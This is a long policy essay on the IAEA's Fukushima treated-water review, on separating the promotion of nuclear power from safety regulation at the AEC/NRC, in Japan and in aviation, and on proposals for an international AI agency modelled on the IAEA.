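Arjun Makhijani (2023), in *TEPCO's ALPS-treated Radioactive Water Dumping Plan Violates Essential Provisions*, points out that the Agency's own requirements assume no dose is free of risk. Makhijani runs a research institute near Washington and sat on a scientific panel that advised the Pacific Islands Forum, the regional organisation of Pacific states. He is right that the predicted harm is not zero, but it is extremely small. If ten million people each received the highest estimated dose every year for 30 years, their collective dose would be about 9 person-sieverts. At a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.5.

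The Agency did not always explain this carefully. Makhijani quotes an IAEA representative who told the Forum and its panel in June 2023 that nature produces "thousands of kilos" of tritium a year, compared with 10 grams from Fukushima over 30 years. UNSCEAR's figures imply between 0.1 and 1.6 kilograms a year, so the representative's figure for natural production was at least a thousand times too high. The Fukushima figure was also too high, because 30 years at the ceiling would release less than 2 grams. With both numbers corrected, the annual discharge is still less than a thousandth of annual natural production.

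### The task force and its report

The IAEA and Japan signed terms of reference on 8 July 2021, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Publication of the IAEA Comprehensive Report on the Safety Review* (2023). The terms limited the Agency to checking whether the discharge would meet international safety standards. The review had three parts: the protection of people and the environment, the work of Japan's regulator, and independent sampling.

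Grossi set up a task force of IAEA staff and 11 outside experts, chaired by a senior IAEA official. The experts came from Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, France, the Marshall Islands, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and Viet Nam. The governments of several of these countries, or of their neighbours, were hostile to the plan, which made it harder to dismiss the group as biased towards Japan. But the experts served as individuals and only advised the IAEA, which was responsible for the conclusions. The Chinese member, Liu Senlin, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the final report was hasty and had made limited use of the experts' opinions.

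The Agency also compared measurements that several laboratories made separately on portions of the same sample, which makes a laboratory's mistakes easier to spot. The first results for the treated water, in May 2023, gave the Agency confidence in TEPCO's measurements.

On 4 July 2023 Grossi handed the final report to Japan's prime minister. The main findings in its executive summary are that the approach to the discharge and the related activities of TEPCO, the regulator and the government "are consistent with relevant international safety standards", and that the discharge, as TEPCO then planned it, "will have a negligible radiological impact on people and the environment".

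In his foreword to the report (IAEA, 2023), Grossi called the release a national decision and said the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement of that policy". He repeated this in a reply in Tokyo, where, according to JAIF, he also said the report contained everything Japan needed to decide on "moving to the next stage".

Many people took the report as approval anyway. Nuclear Engineering International described it as "approving the plan" and reported that South Korea's government respected the approval. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group opposed to nuclear power, took the disclaimer more seriously than some of the Agency's supporters did. CNIC (2023) argued that the Agency had assessed the equipment and the environmental effects of the water but had not justified releasing it.

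### Did Japan ask too late?

The IAEA was involved before Japan chose to discharge the water. Critics often say that Japan consulted the Agency only after making that choice, which is true of the 2021 review. But an IAEA mission in 2018 had urged the government to decide quickly what to do with the water. In February 2020 a Japanese advisory committee reported on the options, and the government asked the Agency to review the committee's work. The IAEA's report came out a year before Japan made its choice. According to JAIF, it found that releasing the water as vapour or into the sea was "technically feasible" in both cases.

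A narrower form of the criticism still holds, because a feasible method may not be the best one available, or worth using at all. The terms of the 2021 review excluded that question. In its first mission report, the IAEA limited the review to the safety of carrying out Japan's chosen policy, as the government had requested. The review did not cover the wider decommissioning of the plant.

Grossi made matters worse by giving his opinion early. As soon as Japan announced its decision, he called the method "technically feasible and in line with international practice", as the Government of Japan (2021) later reported with approval. The statement was defensible, since most nuclear plants release water containing tritium. But it made the review look like a search for evidence to support a conclusion he had already reached. He could have offered Japan technical help without commenting on the method.

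Host governments choose the questions in other IAEA reviews too, as Belarus did at Ostrovets, so the narrow scope alone does not show the influence of the Agency's promotional mandate. The nuclear industry had an interest in the result, since a finding that diluted tritium was dangerous would have raised questions about coastal reactors everywhere. But nobody has shown that this interest changed a measurement or a dose estimate.

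### What the safety standards say about justification

The Agency's General Safety Requirements say governments or regulators "shall ensure that only justified practices are authorized". Under General Safety Guide No. 8 (GSG-8), which explains how to meet those requirements, a practice that exposes people to radiation is justified if its expected benefits to individuals and society are judged to outweigh the harm. The guide adds that radiation may be only a small part of the harm, and that economic, social and environmental factors count too.

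These texts give the decision to governments, which supports the Agency's view that it should not decide whether Japan released the water. But the Agency could have checked how Japan had made that decision. Makhijani quotes Agency representatives as telling the panel in June 2023, "we are not reviewing any justification". A month later the Agency declared the discharge consistent with the relevant standards. Those standards include the requirement to authorise only justified practices, so the finding sounds broader than the review it was based on.

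The full report has a two-page section on justification, but the executive summary omits both the subject and Grossi's disclaimer. The Agency could have told readers in one more sentence that it had not assessed whether the discharge was justified or whether Japan had a better option. The omission fits the critics' prediction that the Agency's summaries will be more reassuring than its reports. However, Grossi gave the disclaimer to the world's press, which suggests that the Agency was not trying to hide it.

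Japan itself also seems to have given the question little attention. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research's *Response of four Pacific Islands Forum Independent Expert Panel members* (2023) describes a meeting a month before the Agency's report. By the members' account, it became apparent there that Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority had considered two other safety guides but not what GSG-8 says about justification. In a letter on 29 June, which the members quote, Japan accepted that GSG-8 was also relevant.

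### The Pacific panel's objections

The panel had five members. Buesseler, Makhijani and colleagues (2022) set out their views to the Forum in a first summary, *Planned Release of Radioactively Contaminated Cooling Water*, and four of the five signed the reply to Japan a year later. They argue that the discharge cannot be justified for other Pacific countries because those countries will receive some radiation and no benefit.

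Japan answered that GSG-8 requires a benefit for society overall, not for each country. It also said the decision should cover the plant's whole decommissioning. The tanks occupy land that workers need for other facilities, so emptying them helps to remove the wreckage, which in Japan's view benefits everyone.

The panel replied that the Pacific is not one society, because its other governments had no say in Japan's decision. This is a strong objection to how Japan decided. GSG-8 doesn't specify whose society counts, but the objection is less convincing as a reading of the guide, because a rule that every affected country must benefit would forbid almost any discharge that crosses a border, including routine ones from reactors in many countries.

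In its answer, Japan justified the discharge by the benefits to decommissioning, which were supposed to outweigh the radiation risk. The Agency's review examined that risk closely but did not assess the benefits.

The panel also counts damage to reputation as harm. Before the discharge began, South Koreans were hoarding sea salt, fearing contamination, and Japanese fishing communities opposed the plan despite a reported offer of 50 billion yen. GSG-8 supports counting such losses. But fear can come from exaggerated warnings as well as from the discharge, and a rule that always counted the resulting losses in full would let opponents make a project unjustified by frightening people. Compensating people who lose business seems better than ignoring them or giving them a veto.

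#### The concrete alternative

Radiation protection also requires optimisation, which means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. The panel proposed treating the water with ALPS and then using it to make concrete for the site or for tsunami barriers. Tritium's radiation travels only a few thousandths of a millimetre in concrete, so almost none would reach anyone. The panel expected the concrete plan to empty the tanks much faster than a 30-year discharge.

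Japan had objected informally to the proposal, saying that the water was too salty and that some would evaporate during mixing. The panel thought both problems were either minor or solvable, and complained that Japan had never studied the proposal seriously. It rejected Japan's claim to have already considered the idea, because the version TEPCO looked at in 2016 was very different.

The amount of concrete may be a bigger obstacle. Ordinary concrete needs very roughly 200 litres of water per cubic metre, so 1.3 million cubic metres of water would make about 6.5 million cubic metres of concrete, more than twice as much as the Hoover Dam contains. Japan could perhaps use that much on its coast, but somebody would have to pay for it, and nearby towns would have to accept it. It would also reduce radiation doses very little, since the estimated doses are already far below the regulator's limit.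 Optimisation doesn't require a government to spend a great deal on such a small reduction.

A proper comparison of the options would have shown whether the panel or Japan was right about the cost, but the Agency considered optimisation only within the discharge plan. *Involvement of the IAEA in Discharge of "ALPS Treated Water"* (Ministry of the Environment, Japan, 2024) reports that the task force wanted Japan to revisit optimisation as part of the overall decommissioning, once it had more operating experience.

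### Disputes over the measurements

The panel also doubted the data. *Expert Panel Memorandum Summarizing Our Views* (Hooker, Dalnoki-Veress and Richmond, August 2022) drew on TEPCO's figures for the tanks' contents and on meetings with Japanese officials and the IAEA. In its later reply to Japan, the panel called the sampling of the tanks biased and insufficient, and pointed to "bizarre" readings of tellurium-127, which should have decayed away years earlier.

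These objections matter less for the water TEPCO has already released, because TEPCO mixes and measures each batch before discharge, so nobody has to rely on old samples from a few tanks. They matter more for the water still in tanks, especially those with radioactive sludge at the bottom, because TEPCO will have to show that ALPS can clean that water too.

The four scientists also criticized TEPCO's experiments on marine life. TEPCO was feeding its test fish commercial pellets, whereas wild fish would eat worms and shellfish that had absorbed radioactive material, so the experiments could miss any build-up through the food chain. This criticism is sound, but it does not show that a dangerous build-up will happen. Monitoring wild fish can test for one directly.

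### China's position and the claims about money

Among governments, China opposed the discharge most forcefully. It joined Russia in sending Japan detailed questions about the decision, the long-term effects and the quality of the monitoring. In a 2023 reply that the IAEA circulated, Japan accused China of spreading unfounded claims and ignoring offers of a briefing. *Legal responses to Japan's Fukushima Nuclear Wastewater Discharge into the sea* argues from China's side that the law of the sea obliges Japan to prevent pollution from spreading to other states and to assess the risk beforehand.

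Japan often answers Chinese criticism of the discharge by noting that China's own reactors release tritium. The Qinshan plant released about 143 trillion becquerels of tritium in 2020, more than six times the yearly limit for the Fukushima discharge. China replies that the Fukushima water is different because it has touched melted fuel. That is a fair reason to check the water for strontium and caesium, but not to treat its tritium as more dangerous.

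China banned all Japanese seafood on the day the discharge began. In September 2024 the two governments announced that Chinese experts would take part in extra sampling within an IAEA framework and that China would gradually resume imports. In June 2025 China reopened its market to seafood from most of Japan, but not from Fukushima and nine other prefectures, and its customs authority said the sampling had found nothing abnormal. China stopped the imports again in November 2025. Its stated reason was the need for more monitoring, but the decision came during a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. South Korea's ban on seafood from Fukushima and seven nearby prefectures had been in place for ten years when the discharge started.

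The most serious accusation against the Agency has the least evidence. In June 2023 a South Korean website published what it said was a leaked Japanese document describing a payment of more than a million euros to the IAEA and advance access to the report. Japan's foreign ministry called the story groundless, and Grossi also denied it. Nobody has authenticated the document. Early access would not prove that Japan had edited the conclusions, since the hosts of INIR missions also see drafts.

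Japan openly funds the Agency through its dues and donations for work at Fukushima. Critics may reasonably object to a country helping to pay for a review of its own plan. But China pays far more in dues than Japan, and the review still did not reach the finding China wanted.

### Results to late 2026

TEPCO had completed 22 rounds of discharge by 17 August 2026, counting forward from the 19th, which Jiji Press' *Fukushima N-Plant Begins Treated Water Discharge for FY 2026* (2026) reported in April. Each round releases about 7,800 tonnes, so the total is roughly an eighth of the volume stored in the tanks in 2022, and new contaminated water keeps accumulating. TEPCO plans to release 62,400 tonnes this financial year. Qazinform's *Fukushima plant concludes latest treated water release* (2026) reports that tritium in seawater and seafood has stayed well below Japan's safety standards.

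The task force made five missions between the start of the discharge and December 2025. Japan's Ministry of the Environment notes that none of the first four reports identified anything inconsistent with the safety standards. The fifth reached the same conclusion. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA backs Fukushima discharge* reports that IAEA staff at the plant had found tritium far below Japan's operational limits in 19 batches.

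The extra sampling has continued despite China's renewed ban. *The safety of the discharge of ALPS treated water*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists results of this sampling from July and September 2026. In October, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, experts from China, South Korea, Russia and Switzerland sampled the water just after dilution so that their own laboratories could measure the tritium. This sampling is better evidence than the Agency's assurances alone, because China would have had strong reason to announce a bad result.

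### Objections that measurements cannot settle

The data show that TEPCO can measure its own water reliably and that the released batches met the limits. They do not yet show how well ALPS will treat the water in the most contaminated tanks, or whether strontium and other long-lived substances will build up in sediment over 30 years. More monitoring can resolve both questions, but some of the results will come after most of the water has been discharged.

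Measurements cannot determine whether Japan was entitled to decide on the discharge for the rest of the Pacific. *Precautionary Principle in Adjudicating Uncertainties* describes a related choice about whether to treat uncertainty as a reason to proceed with safeguards or as a reason to pause. Two governments could accept every figure in the Agency's reports and still disagree on whether to proceed.

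Pacific leaders disagreed. In August 2023 Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, said he was satisfied with the IAEA's report, while Epeli Lesuma, a campaigner quoted by Vosayaco, said it was disappointing that leaders were not following the experts they had appointed. The region's foreign ministers later agreed to reinstate the panel. PINA, a Pacific news agency, reports that the Forum's chair wanted the region to build its own monitoring capacity and the IAEA to stay involved throughout.

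## What happened where promotion and safety were separated

If the IAEA's promotional work distorts its work on safety, the obvious remedy is to give the two tasks to different bodies. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1974 and Japan did so in 2012, and in 1996 the US Congress tried something similar for aviation. All three reforms followed an accident or a loss of public trust. The nuclear regulators also got new rules and leaders around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the separation itself achieved.

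### The US Atomic Energy Commission

Under a 1954 law, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to make nuclear weapons, encourage companies to build reactors, and protect the public from those reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

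The licensing of the Fermi 1 reactor was an early example of this conflict. In January 1956, a group of utilities applied to build it within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type meant to produce more fuel than it uses. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a conditional construction permit anyway. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that supports advanced reactors, the AEC also withheld the experts' report from Michigan's governor and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review. Fermi 1 partially melted down in 1966 but released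 little radioactivity.

By 1971, experiments had cast doubt on the emergency cooling systems of ordinary reactors. The AEC issued interim rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. An official history by the NRC concludes that the AEC acted hastily to protect public confidence and avoid licensing delays. The hearings that followed took 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the rules. In July 1971, a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

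The AEC could also be strict. Two scientists at a laboratory it funded claimed that if everyone in the country received the maximum permitted dose from nuclear plants, it would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Most specialists thought this far too high, since the limit applied to someone standing at a plant's boundary all year and most plants released less than 3 per cent of what the rules allowed. Even so, in 1971, with its legal mandate unchanged, the AEC proposed design targets that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests. The same year its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders not to expect the AEC to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles".

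By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to split the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), according to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. President Nixon had asked Congress for a separate licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo because he wanted reactors sooner. Congress gave regulation to the new NRC and research and promotion to another agency. Both opened in January 1975, and the promotional agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts the break-up.

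### What the new regulator did differently

The NRC carried on the AEC's licensing and rule-making, but the promoters could no longer overrule its decisions. One early result came in January 1979, when the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the executive summary of an accident-risk study that the AEC had commissioned. The summary compared the danger from reactors favourably with that from fires, dam failures and plane crashes, and critics complained that the report's data did not support this. Critics want this kind of correction from the IAEA, although the NRC took more than three years to make it.

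Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. President Carter's commission on the accident harshly criticized the new regulator. Its chapter *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979) cites evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC's practices. Officials could postpone a difficult safety problem by labelling it "generic", meaning that it affected many plants and no single applicant had to solve it. They were also reluctant to apply new standards to old reactors. The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, but Congress did not do so.

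The largest changes came after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC decided to station at least two inspectors at every plant, tightened the training and licensing of operators, and required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles. It also set up an office to study malfunctions across the industry, because similar faults had occurred at other plants before the accident and nobody had put the information together. The NRC had not made these reforms in the four years after the split, though the split may have made them easier.

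Licensing continued after the separation. In the nine years after August 1980, the NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors, most of which had construction permits from the mid-1970s.

### Promotion returns to American regulation

The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to update its mission statement to say that licensing must be efficient and must not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits. Axios' *What ADVANCE means for nuclear* (2024) called this perhaps the bill's most controversial change. Christopher Hanson, then the NRC's chair, pointed out in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* that Congress had expressly left the agency's independence unchanged. The Act also kept the NRC's duty to provide adequate protection. The "unnecessarily limit" wording resembles the "unduly limiting" clause in the IAEA's own safety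 objective.

The NRC went further than the Act's wording. Its old mission statement said the agency "licenses and regulates" civilian nuclear materials. The new one, which the NRC (2025) announced in January 2025, says the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, is much more openly promotional. It sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050 and directs the NRC to consider economic and security benefits alongside safety. The NRC must decide on new reactors within 18 months and on keeping old ones running within 12. The order also gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and required it to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and the rule that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable.

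POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that, after a year, the NRC claimed to have issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, approved the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan and renewed 18 operating licences. These all measure output or speed. No reactor licensed under the new rules has a safety record yet, so evidence about safety has to come from changes to the system of checks.

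Some of those checks are weakening. Unless the NRC receives significant objections, the advisory committee that questioned Fermi 1 will lose its automatic role in licence renewals and its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research in February 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC's new licensing framework for advanced reactors keeps the general radiation limits but drops a proposed requirement to keep public doses from radioactive releases as low as reasonably achievable (Campbell, 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*, a law firm's commentary). Experienced staff are also leaving, and NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that "interns and fellows" would replace them (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*).

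The NRC has resisted or softened some changes. It dropped a plan to restrict who may speak at licensing hearings for opponents who have no lawyer, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). It also insists that it still reviews every application independently.

A separate order from the same day lets the Energy and Defense Departments authorise some reactors on federal land without the NRC's direct involvement, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. This arguably reverses more of the 1974 reform than any mission statement does, because the Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional role. Under a rule the NRC finalised in October 2026, companies applying for commercial licences may reuse test data from the two departments' reactors.

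Supporters of these changes reasonably argue that a safety regulator may be too slow and too cautious, because the public blames it for accidents but hardly ever for the pollution from a coal plant that a reactor could have replaced. The order's preamble blames the NRC for a decline in new reactors, noting that the country authorised 133 between 1954 and 1978 but has completed only two of those authorised since. The decline is poor evidence against the NRC, since utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978 largely for economic reasons.

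### Japan before and after 2012

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2007, four years before the Fukushima accident, an IAEA review team judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, though it suggested that the law could make this clearer.

The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, NAIIC (2012), which held 900 hours of hearings on the Fukushima accident. It blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco" and called it "clearly 'man-made'". Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2012) extended the charge to the IAEA, but the commission had investigated Japan,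 not the IAEA. The IAEA had a more limited role, in that its reviewers had accepted an arrangement that the commission later found disastrous.

In September 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a commission of five attached to the environment ministry. Most of its first staff came from NISA, but it had stronger powers. In 2013 it issued tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, which it could apply to existing reactors. Only 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2024, compared with 54 in service before the accident. The NRA has also made two decisions that NISA probably would not have made. It barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures, and in 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because there might be an active fault underneath.

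However, the promoters soon recovered some influence. In February 2023 the NRA's commissioners voted four to one to accept a government plan to move the 60-year limit on reactor lifetimes out of the law they administer. The economy ministry now decides on extensions and can exclude years when a reactor stood idle from the 60-year count, while the NRA checks the condition of ageing plants. The dissenting commissioner, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that neither new science nor safety required the change.

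Inspectors may also keep working the same way under a new employer. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and treats a plant as safe once the operator has completed them. It contrasts this with the American approach of setting an objective, such as preventing harm to residents, and leaving the method to the operator. But Carter's commission complained in 1979 that the NRC's vast rulebook made American companies, too, concentrate on compliance instead of safety.

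### Aviation: two words in the law

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was originally required both to promote aviation and to make it safe. According to FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, criticism of this dual mandate grew after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. Congress changed the law that October. A lawmaker who helped write the safety provisions told the Senate that the bill eliminated the dual mandate "to make safety paramount", according to the Congressional Record.

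The change to the FAA's mandate was smaller than it sounded. One of the main amendments inserted the words "safety of" before "air commerce", according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Air Commerce and Safety*. The law still requires the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. In their report on the bill, legislators said they intended only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

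Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Software that Boeing had added to the aircraft pushed the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, under a delegation system that Congress had encouraged. A US House committee found the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". The FAA relied on Boeing because Boeing had the engineers and the information, and a stronger amendment in 1996 would not have given the FAA either.

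### An international body that kept both tasks

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has never separated growth from safety. Its founding convention of 1944 lists the "safe and orderly growth" of international aviation among its aims. Like the IAEA, it writes standards but does not issue licenses. But since 1999 it has run compulsory audits of how well each member state supervises its airlines and aircraft. It publishes the scores and flags the most serious failings.

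ICAO has no power to ground planes, but other countries can act on its audit results. After ICAO flagged Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding new flights, and Thailand spent two years improving its oversight before ICAO removed the flag.

A promotional aim doesn't prevent an international agency from conducting tough, public reviews. Aviation reviews are effective because airlines need permission to land abroad, whereas a reactor's owner rarely needs anything from neighbouring countries. Lithuania found a partial equivalent to refusing landing rights when it banned imports of electricity from the Ostrovets plant, and lenders could apply similar pressure. Audits also have limits. The United States scored about 90 per cent in its ICAO audit, which did not reveal the weakness in how the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

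### How independent is UNSCEAR?

The UN General Assembly created UNSCEAR, its committee on radiation, in December 1955, when fallout from weapons tests was alarming the public. The committee has grown from 15 member states to 31, and each government appoints the scientists who represent it. A very small secretariat in Vienna collects published research and official data, and the committee reviews them and reports to the Assembly.

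UNSCEAR has no duty to promote nuclear energy, but it often uses the same people as the IAEA, which makes it a less useful check on the IAEA's accounts of harm. Fred Mettler and Abel González both worked on the IAEA's 1990 Chernobyl project. Mettler represented the United States on UNSCEAR for many years, and González later represented Argentina. There are few radiation specialists, and most have worked for a nuclear agency, a regulator or a government-funded laboratory. UNSCEAR also depends on the country where an accident happened for much of its data.

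UNSCEAR has usually agreed with the IAEA that nuclear accidents caused less harm than campaigners claim. This is some evidence that the IAEA's mandate did not produce its conclusions, but the evidence is weaker because the two bodies share members. A clear disagreement between them would be more informative.

### Lessons for an agency that licenses nothing

The NRC and the NRA benefited from separation in large part because it left them free to withhold a licence, order repairs or keep a reactor shut. The IAEA has no such powers, so dividing it would bring no comparable gain. The closest it can come is to refuse to soften a standard or to tell a newcomer state that it isn't ready for nuclear power.

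The American episodes about information are more relevant. The AEC's experts saw the problem with Fermi 1, but the AEC, which also promoted nuclear power, decided who could read their report. In 1979 the separate regulator disowned a reassuring summary it had inherited. The IAEA's most doubtful decisions also concern what it told the public, such as the choice of 4,000 deaths for the 2005 press release. An independent body with the right to publish could have helped with such decisions, even without any power over reactors.

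All three national regulators also remained open to pressure from government or from the companies with the most expertise. American presidents and legislators, who had separated promotion from safety regulation, later brought promotion back into the regulator's work. The governments on the IAEA's Board would have the same influence over a new safety agency if they also ran it.

### Proposals for the IAEA

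#### Amending the Statute

Some critics want the IAEA to stop promoting nuclear power, which would require amending Article II. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and ratification by two-thirds of all members, or about 120 states. In 1999 the Conference approved an enlargement of the Board that many members wanted, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect. An amendment to end promotion would be far harder to pass, since it would upset the non-proliferation bargain with developing countries.

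A milder amendment could leave promotion in place, add safety to the Agency's objectives and give safety priority when the two conflict. No state would lose assistance. But ratification would be just as slow, and the FAA's experience suggests that new wording may change little unless staff, money and reporting lines also change.

#### A separate safety body

A new agency could take over the standards and expert reviews, but it would need its own treaty, and states have resisted much smaller steps. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that new plants would have to be designed to prevent large releases of radioactivity, with existing plants upgraded where possible. When the parties met in Vienna in February 2015, they could not agree on an amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

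Money would be another obstacle to a separate safety body, which could lose the technical cooperation projects that nearly double the IAEA's money for safety, along with the contacts those projects create in poorer countries. It would also have to compete with the IAEA for the same specialists.

A smaller change would not need a treaty, because the Statute lets the Director General organise the staff. Reviews of newcomer states could move from the Department of Nuclear Energy to the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security, so that the people who help a country plan its reactor would no longer run its review. The head of the safety department could also report directly to the Board. But both departments would still answer to the same Director General, and reviewers might know less about the countries they visited.

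#### Independent assessment of harm

After an accident, UNSCEAR, the WHO's cancer agency (IARC) or a new panel could estimate the number of victims, and the IAEA could agree not to announce its own totals. This would require no change to the Statute and would address the issue on which the Agency has the strongest interest in a low number. The panel would need the right to publish its own summary and press release. It would also need some members from outside the nuclear field, such as cancer epidemiologists who have never worked for a nuclear agency.

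The host government would still control the medical records and could refuse to share them. UNSCEAR's caution might also leave the public with no total, and newspapers would then probably use whatever figure a campaign group or the industry supplied. Long studies are also expensive. Around 2010, experts IARC had convened proposed a permanent foundation, like the one in Hiroshima, to follow the people exposed at Chernobyl for the rest of their lives. No government or agency has funded it on that scale.

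## Mixed mandates in proposed and existing international AI bodies

Politicians, researchers and company heads have called for an "IAEA for AI" since 2023, usually with the Agency's inspectors in mind. Some also want the new body to spread the benefits of AI, because they expect countries to accept inspection more readily if they get something in return. This would give it a dual mandate much like the IAEA's. Governments have since created several bodies that mix the two tasks.

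### Four jobs for an AI agency

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested that an international authority should inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects. A month later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was open to an agency inspired by the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

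The proposals would give an agency one or more of four jobs: verification, standards, shared access to benefits, and joint research.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security agreements and concluded that an AI agreement would probably need verification, which means checking that nobody trains a dangerous system in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it with a secret programme that defectors later revealed.

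An agency that sets standards would decide which tests developers must run and how well they must protect their models from theft. Inspectors need these rules to verify compliance.

Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace" is modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. As Hatz describes it, member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits broadly and jointly restrict the supply of chips to countries that did not join.

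Joint research would make an agency a promoter in a much stronger sense, because governments would use it to build advanced AI together, perhaps in a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. If the same organisation also wrote the safety rules, it would be judging its own product. The IAEA has never been in that position, because it doesn't build power reactors.

### Belfield's International AI Agency

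*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains one of the fullest proposals for combining monitoring with benefit sharing. It covers frontier AI, meaning the largest current models that might also threaten national security. Belfield proposes national rules, an international agency, an agreement on chips, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would work with companies to train the most advanced models. The project would be separate from the agency, so the inspectors would not work for the developer.

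Belfield adapts the purpose of the proposed AI agency from Article II of the IAEA Statute. The agency would "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of frontier AI to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, so far as it could, that nobody developed or deployed frontier AI unsafely or insecurely. It would write standards, monitor compliance and promote research and access. Promotion could include training people, helping countries obtain computing power and supporting projects for the public good.

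He gives several reasons for wanting such a body. A government that regulates its own companies will want to know that other governments are not undercutting it. Companies would prefer one set of requirements to a dozen slightly different ones. He also expects common standards to increase public trust and give the industry stability, as he thinks they did for nuclear energy.

The main incentive to take part would be access to chips. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. These chips go out of date so quickly that a country could not rely on a stockpile. The restriction would not affect ordinary electronics, since Belfield and his co-authors estimate that only about one chip in 400,000 is this advanced.

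Belfield expects the agency to develop in five phases:

1. National institutes test new frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and agree on methods.
3. Governments turn those methods into common standards at international summits.
4. The agency compares companies' conduct with their promises and tries out remote monitoring.
5. Auditors visit the largest data centres.

An auditor could monitor chips remotely by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen ones. If a chip failed to answer in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing, which would help protect trade secrets.

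#### His replies to critics

Critics of the IAEA comparison say that governments do not agree on the dangers of AI the way they agreed on the dangers of nuclear weapons in 1957. Belfield answers that the main powers already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will produce evidence about the other dangers.

Another objection is that software is intangible, so nobody can inspect it like uranium. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for the process of training one. He estimates that by 2030 a single training run could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. This is a good answer as long as progress depends on enormous training runs, and he admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if that changed.

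He responds to critics who call the IAEA a failure by saying that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. His reply doesn't address whether promoting nuclear energy has distorted the agency's work on safety.

Belfield also blurs the distinction between safeguards and safety. He writes that the IAEA monitors the safety and security of power plants to make sure that firms and states comply with agreed safeguards. The IAEA's rights of entry are mainly for safeguards, and Belfield's agency would extend similar rights to safety. That may well be a good idea, but the IAEA's record is not evidence that states would accept it.

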